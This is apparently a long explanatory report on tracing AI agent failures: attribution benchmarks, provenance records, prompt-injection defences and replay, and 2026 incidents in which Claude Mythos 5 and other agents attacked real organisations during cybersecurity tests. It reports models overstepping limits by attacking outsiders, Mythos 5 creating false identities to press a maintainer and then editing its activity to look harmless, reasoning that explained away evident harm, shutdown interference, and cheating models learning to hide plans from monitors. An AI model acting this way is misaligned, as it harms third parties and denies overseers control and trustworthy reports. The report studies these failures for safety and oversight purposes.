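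In March, the Model Context Protocol roadmap listed audit trails among the problems companies were having, and the maintainers expected to solve most of these problems with optional extensions. By August, most of the resulting work had gone into authorisation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The new roadmap doesn't mention audit trails. It prioritises agent identity and delegation because current authorisation is designed for a person at a browser, and the plans in Model Context Protocol (2026) include token exchange under RFC 8693. MCP may therefore get a standard way to show who authorised an agent before it gets one for recording what the agent did.

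## The Who&When benchmark: finding which step caused a failure

An intact hash chain and an outside checkpoint can show that nobody altered a log, but an investigator still has to work out which recorded step made the run fail. Researchers call this failure attribution. Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task and pass messages to each other. People designed some of these systems, and an algorithm generated the others. For each log, human annotators marked the agent they held responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

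The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be a failed run, and let τ[t] be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : τ[t] succeeds }

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from the benchmark in which the agents had to count the films shared by two rankings. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but overlooks *Demon Slayer*, which is in the table. At step 19, the system answers five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, because a correct comparison there would have led to the right count.

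The label on step 16 is the annotators' judgement of what would have happened if that step had been corrected. Nobody corrected it and let the agents continue to find out.

### Scores since 2025

The first three methods tested on Who&When all use a language model to read the log. All-at-Once gives the model the whole log and asks which agent caused the failure and at which step. Step-by-Step goes through the log in order and asks at each step whether the decisive error has occurred. Binary Search asks which half of the log contains the error and keeps halving until one step is left. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the best of these methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. They add that models also did poorly on TRAIL, another collection of agent logs in which people had marked the errors.

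Deng and colleagues ran the three methods again on models from 2026, along with four newer methods and their own, DeFA. These are some of their results with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Exact step | Within three steps | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 62.5% |
| Step-by-Step | 27.2% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Binary Search | 31.5% | 60.9% | 54.9% |
| ErrorProbe, the best of the newer rivals | 43.5% | 65.2% | 59.8% |
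| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 72.3% |

DeFA first builds a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones. Some links, such as the one between a tool request and its reply, follow from the log's format, and a model infers the others from the text. A model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and picks the decisive step.

Nearly half of the rise from 14.2% to 52.7% may come from better models, because Binary Search, a 2025 method, reaches 31.5% here. DeFA's advantage also depends on the investigator needing the exact step. An investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps would do almost as well with All-at-Once, which gets within three steps in 68.5% of cases.

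DeFA may not be the best method of the year. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the highest step-level accuracy on both parts of the benchmark for its own method, EMFA. Deng and colleagues did not include EMFA in their comparison.

### What a correct answer means

Who&When scores methods on how well they agree with its annotators, and some of the annotators' labels are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a crash in 26 of the 58 logs from hand-built systems. The model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the agent that coordinated the others, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 25 of these runs where the script supplied the answer, the annotators blamed the coordinating agent four times and another agent 21 times. An agent's earlier mistake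 might still have been decisive if correcting it would have avoided the rejected request, but nobody has rerun the tasks with those mistakes corrected to find out.

*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, avoids this uncertainty by creating the failures. Its pipeline replays the first part of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and records the failure that follows, so the researchers know where the error is. They produced 12,326 failed runs this way.

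These runs are much easier to diagnose. All-at-Once found the exact step in 69.7% of 300 runs, using the same model that scored 17.9% on the original benchmark. Cleaner labels may account for part of the difference, but inserted errors can also leave clues that natural mistakes would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that in one of the systems used for *Who&When Pro*, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A judge could find the step by looking for where the reasoning ends, without understanding the mistake.

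Many failed runs have no decisive step, meaning an action that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs by customer-service agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline and retail benchmark described earlier. They used replay to find the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

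For such runs, the researchers by convention label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats this rule, since the method's raw accuracy may reflect only where the labels tend to fall.

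Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dispense with labels and test each diagnosis. Their agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

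The subtraction is needed because an agent often does better on a second attempt. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, without correcting it, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

One of their failed runs shows why the decisive step can be hard to define. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the required email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. Seven of these replacements led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which led to success in three of five continuations, compared with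 none with the original step.

Five continuations are too few to be sure that the lookup helped. If it did, the run had at least two steps where a correction could rescue it, and step 34 would count as the cause under Who&When's definition because it came earlier. But that definition depends on whether a correction would have turned the failure into a success, and it sets no threshold for a correction that works three times out of five.

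### Sequence, dependence and cause

Readers can infer a false cause even from a large collection of accurate logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 runs from ActBench, an agent-safety benchmark, in which an attack succeeded. In 84.9% of them, the malicious content reached the agent in a response from an online service. But the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify, so the successful attacks roughly matched the mix of tasks and don't show that agents trust service responses too much. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with an effect in either direction or none.

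A single run raises the same difficulty. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a conference's web page and email the organisers to confirm a place. The page also contains the sentence "Email events@conference.example to confirm your place." The action trace is short:

1. The agent receives the user's request.
2. It calls `read_page` and receives the page.
3. It calls `send_email` with the organisers' address.

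The user's request or the sentence on the page may have prompted the email. The table shows what four invented agents would each do if the request or the page were different.

| User asks for an email | Page asks for an email | Agent that obeys the user | Agent that obeys the page | Agent that obeys either | Agent that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sends | Sends | Sends | Sends |
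| Yes | No | Sends | Does not send | Sends | Does not send |
| No | Yes | Does not send | Sends | Sends | Does not send |
| No | No | Does not send | Does not send | Does not send | Does not send |

The top row shows the logged run, in which all four agents behave identically. But unlike the agent that obeys the user, the agent that obeys the page would follow a stranger's instructions in a later run.

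Sequence, dependence and cause are easy to confuse. *Sequence* means the agent read the page before it sent the email, which the log establishes if its order is reliable. *Dependence* means either that information from the page was available when the model wrote the call, or that a value in the call came from the page. FORGE's arrows record the first kind of dependence, which is enough to enforce a cautious rule. *Cause* means a different page would have led to a different email, or to none.

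A claim about cause compares several possible runs, and computer scientists have a general theory of such claims. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Clarkson and Schneider distinguish them from trace properties, which one can check on each run separately. "The agent never emails an outside address" is a trace property, and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs does. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs that a system could produce. For the email, let T be that set. The page has no influence if

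for all σ and σ′ in T: user(σ) = user(σ′) ⇒ email(σ) = email(σ′)

Any two runs with the same user request must produce the same email, whatever the page contains. Security researchers call this kind of condition noninterference. In the table, only the agent that obeys the user satisfies it.

No check on individual runs can replace this comparison. An agent that always sends the email and one that never does both satisfy the condition, because both ignore the page. But every run of an agent that obeys the page could also have come from one of these two, so any check that approves all of their runs must also approve all the runs of the agent that obeys the page.

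Two runs with the same user request but different emails refute the condition, provided the page was the only other difference. Confirming it by testing would require trying every possible page. A single trace can support a causal conclusion only when combined with other knowledge about the system. For example, if the software prevents the page's text from reaching the model that chooses the action, one trace and a proof of that restriction are enough to rule out the page as a cause.

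### Recording where information came from

Better records can establish dependence in more detail. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, record the origin of every argument in a tool call. Each argument has a list of sources, which can include the user's prompt and earlier calls, and a label for how the agent got the value: copied word for word, derived from a source, or generated. For the conference email, the record might look like this:

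| Argument | Value | Source | How the agent got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | `events@conference.example` | `read_page` | Copied |
| Subject | "Confirming my place" | User's prompt | Derived |
| Text | A short message | None | Generated |

Agent-Sentry uses these records to block prompt injections. It learns which sequences of calls and sources of arguments are normal for a particular agent from that agent's earlier legitimate runs. If a call is neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal, the system checks its sensitive values against a list of known values from trusted sources. A language model checks the remaining calls against the user's request. On two public benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

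Those figures measure blocking, not how often the recorded sources were correct. Agent-Sentry has the agent report the sources itself, by adding instructions to the agent's prompt and fields to its tools. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports are not fully trustworthy on their own. An injection that takes control of an agent might also get it to name the user as the source of an attacker's address.

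A correctly identified source can also mislead. If the user writes "the address is on their website", the recipient's address comes from an untrusted page, even though the user wanted the email sent. Conversely, text on the page might lead the agent to email the user's manager at an address from the user's own contacts. Every argument could then have a trusted source even though the decision to send came from the page.

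Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's information among four stores: the model's current input, the session's history, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside environment, such as files and web pages. Besides the arguments, their software records whenever information moves between stores, including when an agent shortens its history to save space, saves a memory or hands work to another agent.

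These moves can separate a cause from its effect. In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction. The page is so long that the software summarises the earlier conversation, and the summary omits a restriction set by the user. The agent also saves some of the page's content to memory. In a later session, it retrieves that memory and takes a forbidden action. A log of the later session's tool calls contains the forbidden action but neither the page nor the lost restriction. The transfer records link the action to the memory, the memory to the page, and the summary to the restriction it omitted.

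To test this, Shah and Kathrotia inserted six kinds of faults into 120 runs. The table shows how often each type of record led to the step where the fault began.

| Records available | Correct step found |
|---|---|
| Standard traces of the agent's operations | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| All transfer records | 98.3% |
| Transfer records without links between pieces of information | 48.3% |
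| Transfer records without approvals and server-state identifiers | 65.0% |
| Transfer records without details of what summaries changed | 83.3% |

The records are small and quick to write. Recording took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and about 82 microseconds for summaries. The average record was 524 bytes.

The 98.3% is not comparable to DeFA's 52.7% on Who&When, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records that would reveal them, whereas the Who&When logs come from unplanned failures. Shah and Kathrotia say their method still needs testing on live agents. The drop to 48.3% is better evidence because it comes from comparing records of the same runs, and it suggests that the links matter more than any other part they removed.

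Records of dependence are most useful for ruling out causes. If the records cover every way information can reach the model, and no chain of links leads from the page to the email, the page cannot have caused the email. If there is a chain, the page may have caused the email, but the chain alone doesn't prove it.

Covering every route is difficult, though. To save computation, a server may keep a model's working data from earlier in a session. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which data left over from a cancelled branch of a run changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The cancelled text was not in the request the model received, so even a complete transcript of that request would have omitted the cause.

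### Running the agent again

An investigator can test whether the user's request or the page prompted the email by changing one of them and running the agent again. MELON, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, does this while the agent is working. Before a tool call runs, MELON gives the model the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. If the model still proposes much the same call, the instruction probably came from the tool results, and MELON blocks the call.

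In the table of four agents, this moves the run from the top row to the third, where only the page asks for an email. The agent that obeys the page still sends it, so MELON raises an alarm. It does the same for the agent that obeys either source, even though the user had also asked for the email. It raises no alarm for the agent that needs both sources to ask, although the page was essential to that agent's decision.

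MELON therefore tests whether the tool results are enough to produce the call without the user's request. Removing the sentence from the page tests whether the call depended on that sentence. The agent that obeys either source would still send the email with the sentence removed, so an investigator who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the page had no influence on it. The investigator has to run both tests to tell all four agents apart. Researchers also vary an agent's instructions in this way to study its motives.

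Replay can also test whether the apparent source of a claim affects how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Because the wording was the same, the change in apparent source must have caused the increase.

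All these tests depend on restoring the situation in which the agent acted. Canale and Soulis can do this because their simulated shop always responds the same way to the same actions. Their software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored copy of an environment can have the same saved data as the original and still behave differently. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, restored each state five times and continued with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. The saved data and the starting values of the random-number generators were identical, but the restored runs still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states with a 5% failure rate and in 20 with a 20% rate. The saved data did not include how many random numbers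 the original run had already used. When the researchers restored that count as well, all 24 matched.

The error was easy to miss because the five copies of each state always matched one another, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal it. The final scores never differed either, because the rules retried failed calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who explains a failure by replay to report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run.

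Language models also add randomness, because they usually choose each word by sampling. An investigator can estimate how often the agent sends the email with and without the sentence on the page, but this test cannot show whether the logged email depended on the sentence. Suppose the agent sends the email 90% of the time with the sentence and 30% of the time without it. In 100 such situations, it would send 90 emails with the sentence present. It would have sent at most 30 of these without the sentence, so at least 60 depended on it. At most 70 did, because there are only 70 situations in which the agent would send no email without the sentence. Between 67% and 78% of the 90 emails therefore depended on the sentence.

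Exact repetition may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not achieve it on the one such service they tried, and they propose comparing repeated runs statistically instead.

The environment may have changed too. The conference may have edited its page, and a sent email cannot be recalled. Saved tool results help only until the changed run makes a call that the original didn't, because the recording has no result for that call. Editing the agent's history can also make it contradict the environment. If an agent deleted a file by mistake and the investigator removes the deletion from the history, the history will imply that the file still exists, so the investigator should also restore the environment from before the deletion.

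Finally, the provider may have withdrawn the model. A newer model from the same company might respond differently to the page, so its behaviour would be weak evidence about why the old one sent the email. An operator that runs a model on its own machines can keep a copy, but one that rents access has to replay the run while the provider still offers the model, which may mean before anyone has complained about the email.

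## Test incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: what the agents knew and intended

Replay can show that a sentence on a web page led an agent to send an email, but not what the agent was trying to achieve or whether it knew it lacked permission. In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each faced those questions about agents that had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. Both had much better evidence than a gateway's log, including the models' reasoning and the ability to rerun the same models from a chosen step, but Anthropic still withdrew part of its first explanation within six weeks.

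### A testable definition of intention

An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action not led to that outcome. If an agent has emailed a sales report to the wrong address, an investigator can test whether it was a mistake or a deliberate leak by restoring the run to the point before the email and adding a note that the address belongs to an outsider. An agent that wanted to reach the finance team now has a reason to choose another address, while one that wanted to leak the report sends it as before.

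As with other replays, the result is a difference between two rates:

P(action | the agent believes it serves the outcome) − P(action | the agent believes it does not)

A large difference is evidence that the agent intended the outcome. The formula refers to beliefs because an agent can respond only to information it has and accepts. If the agent dismisses the investigator's note as a trick, the rerun doesn't test whether it intended the outcome. If either of two outcomes would have been reason enough to act, the investigator has to remove both.

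On this definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. If it obtains a password to read a file, it intends to obtain the password. But it does not intend side effects, even those it foresees. An agent that emails a large attachment does not intend to take up space in the recipient's mailbox, because it would have sent the attachment even if it took up none.

Intention is therefore separate from knowledge, and both are separate from authorisation.

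| | What an investigator asks | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the action depend on serving this outcome? | Reruns in which the action no longer serves it |
| Knowledge | Did the agent take the relevant fact to be true when it acted? | What it had read, what it wrote, and whether its choices change with the fact |
| Authorisation | Had someone entitled to permit the action done so? | The instructions and the consent of whoever owns the target |

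An agent can intend to enter a computer, sincerely believe that it may, and have no permission from anyone.

### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still disabled it in 7 of 100 runs.

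This looked like self-preservation, but the model could have been trying to keep the computer running only so that it could finish the maths problems.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment with instructions that made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The interference disappeared in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also always complied when the researchers asked them to shut down at once, with no task in the way.

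The second experiment is the better test of motive. Blocking an immediate shutdown would have kept the model running but would not have helped it finish a task, so a model that wanted to survive should have blocked it. The result with rewritten instructions is weaker evidence, because a model that wanted to survive but obeyed clear orders would also have stopped interfering.

Palisade replied with a larger set of experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite instructions not to. The rate depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was, and on whether the prompt's wording suggested self-preservation. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

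The reply makes it hard to attribute all the interference to ambiguous wording. It is weaker evidence that the models were trying to survive, because they still had a task to finish and could have disobeyed the order for that reason. The interference is a problem for an operator who relies on the off switch, whichever motive is right.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six runs. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed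 the access.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to find a piece of hidden data, the flag, on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to the public versions.

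In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had missed it in July because its search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | As part of a simulation | Continued until the session timed out |
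| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company with the same name as the fictional target | As a real company, which it assumed was in scope | Continued |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's systems | At first as part of a copy of the internet, later as real | Stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Entered a third party's machine | As part of the exercise | Continued |

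SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target at the start of its run, which made the exercise impossible, and tried eight times to quit. It had no way to leave, so it looked for another way to complete the task.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. For Mythos 5, the main evidence was the model's own reasoning. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates of the sites it visited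 and because the year on the computers was 2026.

### What the reruns added

By September, Anthropic thought it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. The company had since tested those statements in several ways, and Mythos 5 had the worst results.

It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled a result as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise had not addressed whether they were real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the run's history led it to read the same evidence differently.

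Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, around action 70 of 1,881, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around the time of publication, near action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. It jumped to about 40% after the software later replaced the conversation with a shorter summary. Whether the agent appears to have known what it was doing therefore depends on which step of the run an investigator examines.

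To see whether belief affected conduct, Anthropic edited the transcript and let the model continue.

| Edit | What the model then did |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as it did without the edit |
| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route; in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
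| A reminder that only named systems were in scope, as the last message | Stopped at once in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped at once in 40% of reruns |

In 88% of the reruns with stronger signs, the model wrote that the target might be real, compared with about 11% without the edit. But it went ahead just as often with the edit as without it.

These results provide quite a lot of evidence about intention. An agent that wanted to harm outsiders would have had no reason to stop when it learned that its target was an outsider. Mythos 5 did stop, and in some reruns it looked for a harmless way to do the same thing, as one would expect if it wanted the flag. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the package could no longer lead to the flag and see whether it still published the package. Anthropic's edits varied how real the target looked, which tests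 what the model knew and how much it cared about the risk.

The results leave open to argument whether the models knew they were attacking real targets. A model that writes that the internet may be real can still think a simulation more likely, and in one exchange Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If it sincerely believed this, it acted recklessly but did not know that it was attacking strangers. There is a reason to doubt its sincerity, though, because when Anthropic's researchers asked why it would proceed at 5%, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. When the researchers pressed the model in this way after it had admitted some possibility of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

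Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and found no sign that the model was aware of being dishonest. Anthropic acknowledges that the reruns are limited because each begins partway through a transcript full of the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may just be continuing. The difference between 90% and 40% in the table suggests that this effect is strong.

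The other two models Anthropic studied in depth differed from Mythos 5 in what they knew about their targets and what they believed they were authorised to do. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company shared the fictional target's name and could be reached from the exercise network. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its conduct depended on its mistaken belief that it had permission. The Opus 4.6 run can charitably be read the same way, since in answer to follow-up questions that model never identified its target as an unrelated third party.

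Anthropic was cautiously optimistic in July because the internal research model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. But the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so even a well-recorded single run is poor evidence of what a model tends to do.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the tests within about an hour of finding the cause. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

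AISI's case differs from Anthropic's in what the agents were told. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits, which it might have taken as a hint to go beyond them. But AISI points out that agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

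In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. After someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. One agent also left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

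Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But they weren't fully independent, because the shared accounts let some agents build on what another had left behind. The total of 19 actions is an even worse guide to how often this happens, since most came from one agent's sustained effort.

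In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and described the evidence as a "mixed picture". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that an agent's awareness that its targets are real may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but does not by itself settle any legal test of intent.

Whether the agent intended to deceive the maintainer is a separate question from what it knew. The false identities evidently served to get its change approved. Intention could be tested by checking whether the agent still created them for a project that accepted changes without review. If it did not, it intended to deceive the maintainer as a means to its goal, even if it believed the maintainer was a simulated character. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of its pursuit of the task.

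In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into how alignment failures contributed to the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

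The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and then either let it continue or questioned it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The newspaper also reports that the model's faulty arguments always erred in the same direction, and that it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Honest mistakes in a confusing environment should sometimes make the model too cautious, so this pattern is better evidence of bias than any single bad argument.

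Anthropic found that one plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. Where the statement appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while AISI put its own in a summary of earlier events. In Anthropic's reruns, the reminder about scope lost much of its effect after only three turns. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks and targets also differed. The more worrying possibility for AISI's incident is that the model would have continued even if it had accepted that it was acting against someone real.

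Anthropic also replayed the UK incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A faulty prompt and open internet access cannot explain that gap, because all four models started from the same situation. The gap was smaller in Anthropic's simulation of its own package incident, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

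### Chain of thought as evidence of motive

The July account of Mythos 5 went wrong by treating the model's chain of thought as a report of its beliefs. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer, and they had reasons to doubt that models' reasoning was faithful well before the incidents. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into the questions they gave to models. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

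A model's written reasoning can still be very useful for catching misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The cheating model often wrote down what it was about to do. But when the researchers trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to cheat without writing down its plan.

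These findings are consistent if monitorability, meaning how well a reader can predict misconduct from a model's reasoning, does not require the reasoning to include everything that influenced the model. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of misconduct, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of innocence, because the reasoning also left out the hints most of the time.

The 2026 incidents add a harder case, in which the model's reasoning openly describes the danger and then explains it away. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the chain of thought after a run to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents, but it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code, which does not see the agent's messages, would have blocked two of the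 three main incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a test.

Asking the model afterwards has similar weaknesses, because its answers about the same facts can change with the wording and the stated audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed, but the tools can produce made-up explanations.

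Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable for understanding a single passage, but Anthropic's reruns seem more convincing as evidence of motive, because they compare what the model does under different conditions and do not depend on the model's honesty. Language models classified most of the outputs in all these experiments, and a classifier that is somewhat too strict or lenient distorts a comparison between two conditions less than it distorts a single rate.

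### METR's proposal for investigations

The companies that trained and tested these models also wrote the first accounts of what went wrong. On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a proposal titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do across many similar situations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log all incidents in which agents violate human intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones.

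Such an investigation would cover the misconduct itself and its origin in training. On the misconduct, METR wants to know:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards;
- how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident;
- whether it took active steps to deceive people;
- whether several copies of a model colluded;
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

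Investigators tracing the origin of the behaviour would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

Investigators could not learn most of this from a log of tool calls. METR therefore asks for complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, searches of the training data for similar behaviour, and the ability to run every model involved. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would test for a cause in the training data, much as replay tests for one in a transcript. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposes shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

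The emphasis on conditions and alternatives suits the Mythos 5 case, because the most informative evidence there came from changing the transcript. Tracing the behavior to its origin in training will be difficult. Anthropic tried and found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

METR's method for describing incidents also depends on what the agent knew. METR (2026) rates each incident on two scales: overreach, which is how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond the user's intended scope, and deceptiveness, which covers steps to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Mythos 5 would be difficult to place on the overreach scale because of the doubts about what it knew. Its two incidents are easier to distinguish on deceptiveness. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its tests,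 whereas in AISI's test the agent edited its earlier activity when a person challenged it.

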